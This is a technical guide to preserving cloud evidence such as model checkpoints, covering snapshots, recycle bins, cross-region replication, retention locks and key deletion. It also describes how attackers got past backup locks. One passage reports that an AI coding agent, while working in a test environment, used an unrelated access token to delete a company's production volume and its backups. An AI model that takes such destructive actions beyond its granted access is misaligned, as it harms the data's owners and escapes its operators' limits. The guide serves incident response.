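AWS keeps a deleted snapshot only if the customer has set up Recycle Bin beforehand. AWS's *How does Recycle Bin work?* describes rules that cover either every snapshot in a region or only those with particular tags. A rule can hold deleted snapshots for 1 to 365 days and deleted disks for 1 to 7 days. If no rule matches, deletion is permanent. The first rule in a region may not take effect immediately, according to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, so a rule created during an incident could miss the next deletion.

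A snapshot in the bin is close to frozen. Nobody can delete it early or use it to create a disk, and AWS suspends any sharing with other accounts. AWS's *Recover deleted snapshots from the Recycle Bin* says that users can't view it unless they are granted a specific permission. But its retention timer keeps running, and a user with permission to restore the snapshot can put it back into use, which also restores its old sharing settings. A rule can also exempt snapshots with certain tags, so someone who can add such a tag before deleting a snapshot can bypass the bin.

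Customers can now sometimes recover deleted Google Cloud snapshots, although Google's general guide says they can't. *gcloud beta compute snapshot-recycle-bin-policy update*, last updated in September 2026, describes a recycle bin in beta that a customer can set up for a project or a whole organization. A related command lists the deleted snapshots that can still be recovered and when Google will purge each one, so it is worth running before concluding that a snapshot is gone.

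Azure Backup, Microsoft's managed service, keeps deleted backups for 14 days by default, but that may not apply to snapshots and disks that customers manage themselves. In *If a managed disk is deleted using terraform*, Davenport (2025) asked on Microsoft's forum whether the company could recover a disk deleted by mistake. A volunteer moderator replied that it couldn't without an existing backup or snapshot.

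### Managed backups and vaults

Managed backup services such as AWS Backup, Azure Backup and Google's Backup and DR Service take copies on a schedule, store them in a "vault" and delete each one when its retention period ends. A vault has its own permissions, so a person who can delete a server's disk may be unable to delete its backups. By default, AWS Backup captures all of a server's disks at the same moment, according to documentation quoted on AWS re:Post.

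The separate permissions also mean that a freeze has to cover both the vault and the snapshots. When AWS Backup manages a snapshot, users can't delete it through the ordinary server controls, but a user with the right permissions can still delete it through the vault. Some services let customers lock a vault to prevent such deletions.

Microsoft says that Azure Backup automatically turns on soft delete for backups and vaults, and that customers can't turn it off in regions where this protection applies. According to Microsoft's *Configure and manage soft delete in Azure Backup*, written for its China service, customers can still disable it for one of the two vault types, so a team should check the setting on each vault.

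Restoring a backup for investigators raises the same encryption problem as sharing a snapshot. AWS Backup can copy an encrypted backup to another account only if the owner shares the key. In Azure, customers can't restore a disk directly into another subscription if the disk is encrypted with a key they manage, and that key must be active for any restore to work.

### Databases and data warehouses

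Databases often hold a training run's records, such as its settings, its test results or the labels on its data. Restoring from a nightly snapshot alone would lose up to a day of changes, so managed database services also continuously save the transaction log, which lists every change in order. To recover the database as it stood at 14:32 on Tuesday, the service loads the last snapshot from before that time and replays the log up to 14:32. Engineers call this point-in-time recovery. It normally creates a new database, which leaves the current one untouched for comparison.

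The log covers only a limited period. Amazon's RDS database service keeps automated backups for up to 35 days, and Azure SQL Database keeps them for 7 days by default and up to 35. Each day, the oldest day of history is lost. A manual snapshot stays until somebody deletes it, but it records a single moment, so investigators can't use it to follow changes minute by minute. As with disk snapshots, the owner can't share an RDS snapshot encrypted with the account's default key, according to AWS's *Sharing encrypted snapshots for Amazon RDS*.

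Data warehouses, which store very large tables for analysis, may hold a training dataset directly. Many offer "time travel", which keeps replaced data for a set period so that users can query a table as it was at an earlier moment. Google's BigQuery keeps this data for seven days by default. Snowflake keeps it for one day by default and up to 90 in its more expensive editions. Both then hold the data for another seven days, during which customers can't query it and have to ask the provider to recover it.

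Suppose a cleaning script removes two million documents from a BigQuery training table on May 4. On May 9, an investigator can still query the table as it was on May 3 and save the result as a new table, which will remain available after the time-travel window closes. By May 12, that query no longer works, and the investigator has to ask Google to recover the data.

### How a backup schedule deletes evidence

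Backup schedules delete old copies because storage costs money. AWS's *Modify Amazon EBS snapshots* describes "snapshot cleanliness" as standard operating practice, and AWS's Data Lifecycle Manager creates, shares and deletes snapshots automatically. During an investigation, these scheduled deletions remove the oldest evidence first.

Suppose a company takes a snapshot of a disk every midnight and keeps each one for 14 days. On the afternoon of September 24, 2026, a training job overwrites a checkpoint that had been on the disk for a month. When a preservation request arrives at noon on October 5, the company has 14 snapshots, and the three oldest, from September 22, 23 and 24, contain the checkpoint.

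| Date | Snapshot deleted at midnight | Snapshots remaining | Remaining snapshots with the old checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 5, noon | None since the request | 14 | 3 |
| October 6 | September 22 | 14 | 2 |
| October 7 | September 23 | 14 | 1 |
| October 8 | September 24 | 14 | 0 |

The number of snapshots stays at 14 because a new one replaces each one deleted. All 14 restore correctly on October 8, but none contains the checkpoint. The team had two and a half days to save it. As with lifecycle rules, revoking employees' permission to delete would not have stopped the schedule from deleting snapshots.

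If the company used AWS and had a 30-day Recycle Bin rule, the September 24 snapshot would remain recoverable until November 7, because the bin also keeps snapshots that AWS's own services delete. If investigators restored it after the schedule had deleted it, the schedule would no longer control it. But if an engineer deleted the snapshot by hand on October 2 and investigators restored it on October 5, it would still be part of the schedule, and Data Lifecycle Manager would delete it again on October 8.

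Changing the schedule may not protect existing copies. In AWS Backup, a new retention period in a backup plan applies only to future backups, so the team has to extend the existing ones individually. Google lets customers detach a schedule from a disk, but Google Cloud's *Method: recoverableSnapshots.list* shows that a snapshot can have its own retention limit in days. Google's schedules also have a separate setting for what happens to the snapshots after somebody deletes the disk. The team should check when each snapshot it needs expires and copy the oldest ones first, to an account where no schedule applies.

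Azure allows 500 incremental snapshots of a disk at a time, and Microsoft suggests deleting older ones to make room. With hourly snapshots and no deletions, a disk would reach the limit in just under 21 days. After that, a script that makes room automatically would delete the oldest snapshot first.

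## Replication to other regions

Replication copies each object soon after a program saves it, whereas scheduled backups copy a disk every hour or every night. A checkpoint can therefore reach a second region without anyone giving a command, and a freeze may begin while the copy is still in progress. Some services also replicate deletions.

### Immediate and delayed copies

Within a region, replication is synchronous, meaning the service stores multiple copies before it confirms a write. According to Google Cloud's *Data availability and durability*, an ordinary regional bucket confirms a write only after storing the data across at least two zones. Those copies already exist when a training program reports a finished upload.

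Replication between regions is asynchronous. The service confirms the save, puts the object in a queue and sends it to the other region later, so that programs don't have to wait for a distant data center. During this delay, called replication lag, the object exists in only one region.

Some replicas belong to the same account or bucket as the original. Azure's geo-redundancy copies a whole storage account to a paired region, and a Google dual-region bucket stores data in two regions under one name. Other replicas go to a separate bucket that the customer names in a replication rule. S3 and the Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud copy data this way, as do Azure's object replication and Google's cross-bucket replication. The separate bucket has its own permissions and settings, so a team has to freeze it separately.

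### The queue and the published targets

S3 assigns a replication status to each object covered by a replication rule. AWS's *Getting replication status information* lists PENDING, COMPLETED and FAILED for originals, and REPLICA for copies. If a region goes offline, the objects stay PENDING, and S3 resumes copying when the region returns. If permissions are missing or the encryption key is unusable, the status becomes FAILED, and S3 doesn't retry those objects automatically.

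Weights may have reached another region even if their replication status is PENDING or FAILED. If a bucket replicates to several destinations, one failure marks the object FAILED even if the other copies succeeded. AWS's *Detect stalled Amazon S3 live replication to prevent unexpected storage costs* adds that the status can be FAILED when the data arrived but its tags or lock settings did not. A team searching for copies has to look in every destination bucket.

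For geo-redundant accounts, Azure reports a Last Sync Time. Everything written before that time is in the second region, and anything written later may be missing from it. For object replication, Azure can show how many bytes are waiting to be copied and for how long, but Microsoft says users can't see what percentage of the data has been copied.

Each of the three large providers also sells a faster option for some types of replication.

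| Replication | Standard speed | Faster option |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | Most objects within 15 minutes, some up to 48 hours | 99.9% of objects within 15 minutes |
| Azure geo-redundancy | No guaranteed time | Lag of 15 minutes or less for 99% of the month |
| Azure object replication | No guaranteed time | 99% of objects within 15 minutes, on one continent |
| Google dual-region bucket | Target of one hour for 99.9% of objects and 12 hours for all | Target of 15 minutes for all objects |
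| Google cross-bucket replication | Often minutes to tens of minutes for objects under 1 GiB; no upper limit | None |

The standard S3 figures come from AWS's *Why is it taking a long time to replicate Amazon S3 objects*, which also says that large objects can take several hours to replicate.

Large checkpoints can easily fall outside the 15-minute guarantees. According to AWS's *Meeting compliance requirements with S3 Replication Time Control*, the guarantee doesn't cover periods when data moves faster than a default quota of 1 gigabit per second, which customers can ask to raise. Microsoft's *Azure Storage Geo Priority Replication* describes a similar exclusion. At 1 gigabit per second, a 5.6 TB checkpoint takes 12.4 hours to copy. Microsoft's *Priority replication for Azure Storage object replication* also lists an exclusion for objects larger than 5 GB. If 512 processes each save an equal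 share of the checkpoint, every file is about 10.9 GB, which is over that limit. Google's faster option applies to objects of any size.

According to TechTarget, AWS gives customers billing credits when it misses its S3 target, but credits don't help an investigator who needs the missing file. The Stack reported that engineers were still working on a replication backlog in AWS's us-east-1 region about 11 hours after the first alerts.

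A checkpoint is also harder to replicate in full than these percentages suggest, because one late shard makes the whole copy incomplete. A cluster that saves 155 checkpoints a day, each split into 512 files, produces 79,360 files a day. If 0.1% of them were late, those 79 or so files could belong to as many as 79 different checkpoints, about half the day's total. Replicating all 155 would also require about 80 gigabits per second. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry only 19 checkpoints a day, so the operator would have to choose which ones to replicate.

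### Which deletions cross

Under current replication rules, S3 does not copy the delete marker from a plain delete to the destination bucket unless the customer has turned on marker replication, which AWS added in November 2020. AWS's *What does Amazon S3 replicate?* explains that rules in an older format do copy markers from users' deletions. S3 never replicates markers that a lifecycle rule creates, nor does it replicate the deletion of a version by its ID.

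AWS describes this as protection from malicious deletion. An intruder who deletes every version in one bucket leaves the replicas untouched unless they can also delete from the second bucket. But a company that deletes dangerous weights from the source bucket leaves a working copy in the other region.

| Replication | Plain delete of a file | Deletion of a named version |
|---|---|---|
| S3 | Crosses only if the customer replicates delete markers or has an old-format rule | Does not cross |
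| Azure object replication | Crosses; previous versions remain on both sides | Can cross |
| Azure geo-redundancy | Crosses | Crosses |
| Google dual-region bucket | Applies to both regions | Applies to both regions |
| Google cross-bucket replication | Does not cross | Does not cross |
| Alibaba Cloud, versioned buckets | Crosses as a delete marker | Crosses only if the customer chose to sync deletions |

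On Alibaba Cloud, a plain delete in one region can permanently erase the replica in another, even though it erases nothing in the first region. Alibaba Cloud's *Replication behavior in special scenarios* explains that the copied delete marker turns the replica into a noncurrent version. If the second bucket has a lifecycle rule that deletes noncurrent versions after one day, the service then erases the replica.

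When S3 replicates an object, the replica gets the same retention settings as the original, even if the second bucket has a different default. If the original has no retention settings, the second bucket's default applies. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, a hold placed on the original after replication also reaches the replica. AWS's *Replicating metadata changes with replica modification sync* states that, by default, changes to these settings go only from the original to the replica, so a hold placed only on the replica does not protect the original.

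### Files without replicas, and replicas with their own settings

A replication rule generally applies to files saved after the customer creates it. Suppose a company turns on S3 replication on June 1. A checkpoint from May 20 has no replica unless somebody runs Batch Replication, a separate job for existing objects described in AWS's *Replicating objects within and across Regions*. Google's cross-bucket replication also leaves out older files, as does Azure's object replication unless the customer chooses to include them. Turning on replication during an incident therefore doesn't by itself create a second copy of existing evidence.

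Newer files can be missing too. S3 doesn't copy objects from its deepest archive classes until somebody restores them and moves them to another class. If a rule selects files by tag and the training job adds the tag after the upload, S3 skips the file. S3 also doesn't automatically copy replicas to a further bucket, so if bucket A replicates to B and B to C, checkpoints from A don't reach C.

On S3, the owner of the original object also owns the replica by default, but AWS's *Changing the replica owner* describes a setting that transfers ownership to the account that holds the destination bucket. This can protect the evidence from someone who controls the original account, but it can also leave the company's incident team without permission to read or lock the replica. A copy in another country may fall under different laws.

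An S3 lifecycle rule applies only to the bucket it is set on, so removing an expiration rule from the source bucket leaves any rule on the destination in force. A customer might keep the originals for a year and the replicas for 30 days. The replicas can also go straight into an archive class, which costs less, but investigators may have to restore them before reading them.

Investigators may have trouble matching a replica to its original. S3 replication preserves creation times and version IDs, but Azure's object replication assigns new version IDs, and Google's cross-bucket replication doesn't preserve the original timestamps. Comparing cryptographic hashes of the contents is more reliable than comparing timestamps or version IDs.

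### A freeze partway through the copy

Suppose a job finishes saving the 5.6 TB checkpoint at 14:00, and replication to another region starts immediately at 10 gigabits per second. The copy should take about 75 minutes and finish around 15:15, but the incident team orders a freeze at 14:30.

If the service sends the 512 files one at a time, each takes 8.75 seconds. By 14:30, 205 files (about 2.2 TB) have arrived and 307 have not. A service that sends many files in parallel might have moved the same amount of data but completed fewer files.

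If each of the 205 files contains a slice of the weights and optimizer state, they are probably not enough to run the model or resume training. But if the job saved the 0.8 TB of 16-bit weights separately and those files were copied first, they reached the other region in under 11 minutes. The team therefore has to check which files arrived before treating the partial replica as harmless.

Removing employees' permissions at 14:30 doesn't stop S3 from copying, because the service uses its own role. Whether the other 307 files arrive depends on how the freeze affects that role, the encryption keys and the destination bucket.

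Locking the files can interrupt the copy. According to the same answer on AWS re:Post, S3 can't replicate an object with a legal hold if the replication role lacks permission to read the hold. A team that placed holds on all 512 files at 14:30 could unintentionally stop the remaining 307 from being copied. On Azure, Microsoft lists an immutability policy on the destination as a possible cause of failed replication. Alibaba Cloud doesn't replicate even new objects if a locked retention policy protects the destination but not the source.

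### Pausing the copy or letting it finish

Pausing replication limits the number of places where someone could steal the weights, but letting the copy finish gives investigators a complete second checkpoint in case they lose the first.

If the team controls the destination bucket, it can usually let the copy finish at 15:15 without giving anyone new access to the weights. It should first stop any job that could overwrite or delete the originals, because some of those changes would also replicate. It can then block all reads and deletes in the destination bucket while still allowing the replication role to write.

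If the team can't quickly secure the destination, stopping the copy is usually better. The source still holds all 512 files, so the team can complete the replica later, but it can't retrieve weights that an outsider has downloaded. But if the source itself is in danger, for instance because an intruder has permission to delete versions there, the second region may soon hold the only surviving files, and finishing the copy could be worth the added exposure.

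S3 has three ways to stop replication, with different side effects.

| Method | What happens to the copy | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Pause through AWS's fault-testing service | Existing objects may keep crossing for up to an hour | Replication resumes automatically after 12 hours at most |
| Disable the replication rule | S3 stops replicating under that rule | Files that S3 missed need Batch Replication |
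| Remove the role's permissions or access to keys | Replication fails | Failed files need Batch Replication |

The pause is poorly suited to containment. AWS offers it for testing how systems cope with faults, and customers can apply it only to buckets they select by tag. At 10 gigabits per second, an hour of continued copying moves 4.5 TB. In the example, a pause at 14:30 might let objects keep crossing until 15:30, and the whole checkpoint would have arrived by 15:15. Even if the pause worked immediately, it would end by 02:30 the next day.

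AWS's *Managing or pausing live replication* recommends disabling the replication rule and advises against removing permissions, because removing them makes replication fail. During an incident, the team may want replication to fail. With either method, the team should check the destination afterward for files that were already in transit.

In April, AWS announced in *Amazon S3 Lifecycle pauses actions on objects that are unable to replicate* (2026) that S3's lifecycle rules would no longer expire or move objects whose replication status is FAILED. The rules already left PENDING objects alone. A replication failure therefore stops the rules from deleting the originals, although a user can still delete them. The rules resume once someone repairs the replication and the objects are copied. An engineer who fixes the replication could restart the deletion of evidence, so the team should remove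 the expiration rules first.

Stopping Azure's object replication can expose the replica to tampering. While a replication policy is active, Azure blocks other writes to the destination container but allows reads and deletions. Removing the policy to stop the copy also removes the block on writes, so the team should first restrict who can write to that container. To complete the replica later, the team can create a new policy that includes existing files. Microsoft estimates that such a job copies 100 TB a day on average. At that rate, this checkpoint would take about 80 minutes.

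For Azure's geo-redundant accounts and Google's dual-region buckets, restricting access matters more than pausing replication, because the copies in both regions belong to the same account or bucket. Azure may still apply the restriction late in the second region. Microsoft says access lists in accounts with a hierarchical namespace replicate with the same delay as other metadata. If the customer has paid for read access to the second region, someone removed from a file's access list might still be able to read the replica for a while.

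### What a regional failover does

A failover moves work to the second region, usually because the first has stopped working. An unplanned failover on Azure can permanently destroy any part of a checkpoint that Azure hasn't yet copied to the second region, because Microsoft makes that region the new primary and deletes the copy in the original one. If the account in the example used geo-redundancy and somebody started an unplanned failover at 14:30, the 205 replicated files would survive and the other 307 would be lost, even if the disks in the original region were undamaged.

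A planned failover swaps the primary and secondary regions, and Microsoft expects no data loss as long as both stay available. The rest of the checkpoint would therefore be copied to the second region, which preserves the evidence but also completes a copy that a containment team may have wanted to stop. Azure doesn't support a planned failover when the Last Sync Time is more than 30 minutes old, so this option may be unavailable partway through a 75-minute copy.

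Azure also blocks failover for an account that uses object replication until the customer deletes the replication policies. An engineer hurrying to restore service could delete them, which would end the copying and open the destination to writes. While the primary region is down, nobody can perform management operations on the storage account, so a team that waited to change its settings may be unable to do so.

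If one region fails, Google's dual-region buckets automatically switch to the other and keep serving the files already copied there. Files not yet copied are inaccessible until the failed region returns, and Google warns of permanent loss only if something physically destroys the region.

During an S3 outage, the original files remain in their bucket, and customers can redirect their programs to a bucket in another region. AWS recommends two-way replication for this, so that new files are also copied back to the first bucket. If a training job restarts in the second region, disabling only the original replication rule won't stop S3 from copying the job's new checkpoints to the first.

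An outage can also make stopping replication the worse choice. If the team stopped the copy at 14:30 and the first region went offline at 16:00, investigators would have only 205 of the 512 files until that region came back. They would have all 512 if the team had instead secured the second bucket and let the copy finish.

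## Retention locks and legal holds

Retention locks and legal holds block deletion, even by people who normally have permission to delete. A second region protects a checkpoint if the first region fails, but not if one command deletes it from both or if one account controls every copy. Locks and holds are meant for those cases. A retention lock lasts until a fixed date, while a legal hold lasts until someone authorized removes it. A legal hold in cloud storage is only a setting, so a customer can apply one without a court order.

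### How every copy can disappear at once

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, ran hundreds of virtual machines in a "private cloud", a group of servers that Google Cloud reserved for it. In May 2024, Google's systems deleted that private cloud. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google operators had left one field blank when they set it up with an internal tool in early 2023, so the tool set a one-year term with automatic deletion at the end. UniSuper got no warning because Google sends warnings only when the customer requests a deletion.

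UniSuper had a duplicate, but it belonged to the same private cloud and was deleted with it. In a joint statement with Google during the outage, UniSuper (2024) said the two copies were in two "geographies", while Google's later review describes two zones of one region. The backups in Google Cloud Storage were in that same region but survived because they belonged to a different service, which the deletion didn't affect. According to the joint statement, backups with another provider also helped the recovery. By May 13, UniSuper had its website and app working again.

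PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a mismatched credential while working in a test environment. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, in nine seconds. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions across the whole account.

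Crane believed that the backups had been erased too, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest one he could find was three months old. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the command also marked the backups as deleted, which made them look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer sets up its own. It recovered all the data by April 26, but Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy it used. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, quotes both Crane and Railway's chief executive as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. Before that, PocketOS had waited more than 30 hours for an answer.

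Another Railway customer, who lost a volume on April 13, got a less helpful reply. A Railway employee wrote in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletion by this command was immediate and permanent. A customer can't count on a provider's disaster backups even where they exist. Since the PocketOS incident, Railway has held volumes deleted this way for 48 hours, so a volume deleted on a Friday afternoon can be recovered only until Sunday afternoon.

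Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes an attack on a large company's cloud data and backups. The attackers, a criminal group Microsoft calls Storm-0501, found an automated account with the highest administrator role and no second login factor. They reset its password, registered their own second factor and made themselves owners of the company's Azure subscriptions. After copying the data out, they deleted storage accounts, disk snapshots, restore points for servers and containers in the backup vaults.

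Azure refused some of these deletions because of resource locks and immutability policies. The attackers then deleted many of those locks and policies and erased the data underneath, but other immutability policies stayed in place. Microsoft doesn't explain the difference, but a likely reason is that administrators can delete an Azure retention policy until somebody locks it. The attackers encrypted the remaining data with a new key and deleted the key. Azure keeps deleted keys recoverable for 90 days by default, so the company could recover this data, although the attackers still had a copy of what they had stolen.

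### Locks on stored objects

Amazon's S3 Object Lock protects individual versions of an object, so it works only in buckets with versioning on. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes for a retention lock. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can bypass the lock. The request must explicitly include the bypass, but S3's web console adds it by default, so an administrator with the permission may delete a locked version without meaning to bypass the lock.

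In compliance mode, not even the root user, which has full control of the account, can delete the version or shorten the lock. The only way to delete the data early is to delete the whole AWS account, and AWS keeps a closed account's contents for 90 days. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, AWS's engineers can't alter locked objects because they have no access to customers' data. That is a forum answer rather than a contract term, and the deletion at UniSuper shows that a provider's own software can delete things no user asked it to delete.

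A legal hold on S3 is easier to remove. Anyone with permission to place one can also remove it, and the version can then be deleted immediately unless a retention lock also applies. In September, AWS's *Amazon S3 Object Lock now supports variable retention with event holds* (2026) announced an alternative, the event hold, which keeps protecting the object for a set time after the hold is released. If a team places an event hold with a 90-day duration in compliance mode and an intruder releases it on March 1, 2027, nobody can delete the version before May 30. Shortening the duration first doesn't help the intruder, because S3 never moves the protection date earlier.

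Azure's immutability policies also include retention locks and legal holds. They can cover a whole container or, in accounts with versioning, a single version. A retention policy starts unlocked so that customers can test it, and Microsoft recommends locking it within about 24 hours. Once it is locked, nobody can delete or shorten it, and customers can lengthen a policy on a container only five times.

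Azure counts the retention period from when the blob was created. If a team places a 30-day policy on a checkpoint saved 40 days ago, the policy has already expired for that checkpoint and doesn't block deletion, although it still blocks overwriting. Protecting the checkpoint for another 90 days would take a 130-day policy. A legal hold avoids this calculation. A hold on a container must carry a tag, such as a case number, and Azure logs who placed or cleared it. Azure doesn't keep such a log for holds on single versions, so the team has to keep its own chain of custody, the record of who did what with the evidence.

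In Google Cloud Storage, a retention policy applies to every object in a bucket, including those already there, and the retention period counts from each object's creation. An administrator can shorten or remove the policy until someone locks it with Bucket Lock. After that, administrators can only lengthen the period, and Google places a lien on the project to prevent anyone from deleting the project. Google also offers holds on individual objects, which anyone allowed to edit an object's metadata can release. When someone releases an "event-based" hold, the bucket's retention period starts again for that object, so it stays protected for the full period.

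### Locks on snapshots and backup vaults

AWS lets customers lock an EBS disk snapshot for one day to 100 years, in governance or compliance mode. Compliance mode can include a cooling-off period of up to 72 hours, during which an authorized user can undo the lock. On Azure, a resource lock can block snapshot deletion, but an administrator can remove the lock first, as Storm-0501 did.

A vault lock applies to every backup in a managed vault. AWS Backup, Azure Backup and Google's Backup and DR Service all offer one that the customer can make irreversible. In AWS Backup's compliance mode, the customer can remove the lock during a grace period of at least three days. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove it.

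A vault lock prevents backups from being deleted early but doesn't postpone their scheduled deletion. If a company keeps backups for 14 days, a locked vault will still delete each one on schedule, even during an investigation. On AWS, the lock also prevents users from changing a stored backup's expiry date. To keep the backup longer, the company can copy it to another vault or place an AWS Backup legal hold, which suspends expiry until somebody removes the hold.

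| Lock | When it ends | Who can lift it early |
|---|---|---|
| S3, governance mode | On a date | Anyone with the bypass permission |
| S3, compliance mode | On a date | Nobody, short of closing the account |
| S3 legal hold | On removal | Anyone with permission to set legal holds |
| S3 event hold, compliance mode | A set time after release | Authorized users can release it, but not skip the set time |
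| Azure retention policy, unlocked | On a date | Administrators |
| Azure retention policy, locked | On a date | Nobody |
| Azure legal hold | On removal | Anyone authorized to clear it |
| Google bucket policy, unlocked | On a date | Administrators |
| Google bucket policy, locked | On a date | Nobody |
| Google object hold | On removal | Anyone allowed to edit the object's metadata |
| EBS snapshot lock, compliance mode | On a date | Authorized users, during the cooling-off period only |
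| AWS Backup vault lock, compliance mode | Never; each backup expires on its own date | Administrators, during the grace period only |

The table covers only requests from the customer's side. If a customer stops paying for an Azure account, Microsoft's ordinary rules for deleting data apply even when a retention policy is in force. A company that goes bankrupt during an investigation could therefore lose evidence that its own administrators had no power to delete.

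### What a lock leaves open

None of these locks stops anyone from reading the data. Storm-0501 copied the files before trying to delete them, and even a perfect set of locks would not have prevented that theft.

A user can hide a locked S3 object without erasing it. S3 returns an "access denied" error if the user tries to delete a locked version by its ID, but a delete request without a version ID succeeds and hides the object behind a delete marker. An investigator might then conclude that somebody had destroyed the evidence, even though the data is still in the bucket. Lifecycle rules can add the same markers, but they can't erase a locked version until its lock ends.

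Locking an S3 version doesn't stop a program from saving a new version under the same name. The new version has no lock unless the bucket applies one by default. Anyone who then requests the file by name gets the new weights, so someone could substitute an altered model without touching the original. Investigators should record the version ID of the file they want and always request that version. An Azure container policy, by contrast, blocks overwriting but still allows new blobs under new names. It can also break programs that create a blob and then add to it, such as some logging and database backup tools.

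According to Microsoft, an Azure resource lock on a storage account does not protect the account's containers or the objects in them. A user with the right permissions can still delete every container, leaving the locked account empty.

Azure's immutability policies don't extend the grace period of files that are already soft-deleted. A failover can also undo recent changes to a policy. If a team locks a policy at 14:30 and the second region last synchronized at 14:20, an unplanned failover would leave the policy unlocked in the new primary region, and someone would have to lock it again.

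### Destroying the key instead of the data

A lock on an object doesn't cover its encryption key, which the customer often manages through a separate service with separate permissions. On AWS, a user can schedule a key for deletion after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days. If a checkpoint is locked in compliance mode until the end of 2027 and someone schedules its key for deletion on March 1 with a 7-day wait, the checkpoint would be permanently unreadable after March 8, though its 5.6 TB would still be locked in the bucket and billed in full.

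The key stops working as soon as somebody schedules its deletion, so the team can notice failed reads while there is still time to cancel. But nobody normally reads a checkpoint frozen as evidence, so there may be no failed reads, and the team needs an alert on the deletion request itself.

Google Cloud's key service waits 30 days by default before destroying a key. Azure's recovery period is 90 days, but a user with enough permissions can purge a deleted key sooner unless the customer has turned on purge protection, which Microsoft recommends. It also helps to keep the key in an account that the storage administrators don't control, and to keep a second copy of the checkpoint encrypted with a different key, since an intruder would then have to destroy both.

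### Locking millions of existing versions

On Azure and Google, one policy on a container or bucket covers all the files already there. S3 customers have to lock existing versions one by one, usually with a bulk tool called S3 Batch Operations. AWS's *Applying Amazon S3 Object Lock at scale for petabytes of existing data* sets out the steps:

1. Turn on Object Lock for the bucket. This also turns on versioning, but it doesn't lock anything yet. A default retention period would apply only to files saved from then on.
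2. Make a list of the versions to lock.
3. Run a batch job that places a retention lock or legal hold on each version in the list.
4. Read the job's report, which shows any versions that it failed to lock.

Mistakes are most likely in the second step. S3 can generate the list automatically and start the job at once, but that list includes only the latest version of each file. The batch job would then report complete success while leaving any overwritten checkpoints unlocked. Listing old versions as well requires an S3 Inventory report, and the first one can take up to 48 hours.

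AWS's *Maintaining object immutability by automatically extending Amazon S3 Object Lock retention periods* describes a test on one billion objects in which preparation took about 8 hours and applying the locks took 24. Including the wait for a first inventory, the process could take 80 hours. AWS's *Amazon S3 Batch Operations introduces performance improvements* (2025) later announced that jobs of up to 20 billion objects could run up to ten times faster. At best, that would cut the 32 hours of processing to a little over 3, and most of the remaining delay would be the wait for the inventory.

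Checkpoint files are large but not especially numerous. A cluster that saves 155 checkpoints a day, each split into 512 files, produces about 7.1 million files in 90 days. Locking them would take about a quarter of an hour at the speed of the older test. For a single checkpoint, or even a few million files, a team can avoid the two-day wait by using a script to list the versions, up to 1,000 per request. A dataset of a billion small images takes much longer to lock than a model of the same size in terabytes because it has far more files.

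Each version can still be deleted until the job reaches it. A bucket policy that denies all deletions takes effect across the whole bucket much sooner, so it can protect the files in the meantime, but anyone who can edit the policy can remove that protection.

Azure customers who want to lock single versions must first migrate each existing container to support those locks, which can cause delays because Microsoft allows only ten migrations at a time per storage account. The migration can't be reversed. According to Microsoft, it also fails if the container already has a legal hold, so a team that has placed one would have to lift it before migrating. Keeping the hold on the whole container is usually safer.

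### A lock that nobody can undo

An irreversible lock stays in place even if someone set it by mistake. Suppose an engineer wants to keep 90 days of checkpoints for one more year in compliance mode, but types 3,650 days instead of 365. At 868 TB a day, the lock would cover about 78 petabytes. At $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storage would cost about $187 million over ten years, instead of $19 million for the intended one. Moving the files to a cheaper storage class would reduce the bill, but the company couldn't delete them.

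Replication can spread the mistake, because S3 copies the lock settings to the second bucket along with the files. An intruder could also set an overly long lock on purpose. Any user with permission to set retention on S3, which is used to protect evidence, can also lengthen a lock and leave a company paying for decades of storage. AWS lets the bucket's owner set a maximum retention period to prevent this.

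AWS warns that a compliance lock also prevents a company from fulfilling requests to delete personal data the lock covers. If investigators finish their work and decide that a dangerous model should be deleted, the company would have to keep the weights until the lock expired, or close the account and lose everything else in it. Keeping the evidence in a separate account limits what else would be lost.

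For an investigation of unknown length, AWS therefore recommends a legal hold rather than a long compliance lock. But a hold gives little protection against an insider or intruder who has permission to remove it. One compromise is to keep renewing a short lock. AWS's tool for this checks every week and extends any compliance lock that would otherwise fall below a chosen minimum, such as 90 days. If the company stops the tool, the locks run out within months rather than decades. The tool renews locks only on current versions, so overwritten checkpoints need separate treatment. An event hold does much the same without weekly renewals, and it can cover old versions too.

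### Approval by several people and separate accounts

Reversible locks are safer when permission to lift them is separate from permission to delete files. AWS suggests that a company's legal team manage holds during an investigation while its IT staff keep their usual storage permissions. A single stolen IT password would then not be enough to lift a hold and delete the file. S3's newer event holds have permission settings for this purpose.

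Some backup services can require a second person's approval for dangerous actions. Azure Backup does this with a "Resource Guard", a separate object that a different administrator controls. A backup administrator who wants to turn off soft delete, for example, must first get permission from the guard's owner. AWS Backup has a type of vault that AWS holds outside the customer's account. A team of approvers can authorize access to the backups in this vault even if the customer has lost control of that account.

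These arrangements work only if one administrator can't grant themselves both roles. Storm-0501 started with a single account and gave itself ownership of all the subscriptions it could find, so a second approver in the same organization's directory might not have stopped it. The guard or vault should be in a separate directory with separate logins. This may not be enough either, because the attackers had moved between the company's Azure directories through the servers that synchronized its office passwords with the cloud. Microsoft advises companies to give their most powerful cloud administrators accounts with no link to those office systems.

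Separate accounts with one provider can still fail together. An update to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that on May 20, 2026, Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, the company that had hosted PocketOS's database, and took its service offline. Railway's customers had no contract with Google and could not lift the block. A copy with a second provider would survive such a block.

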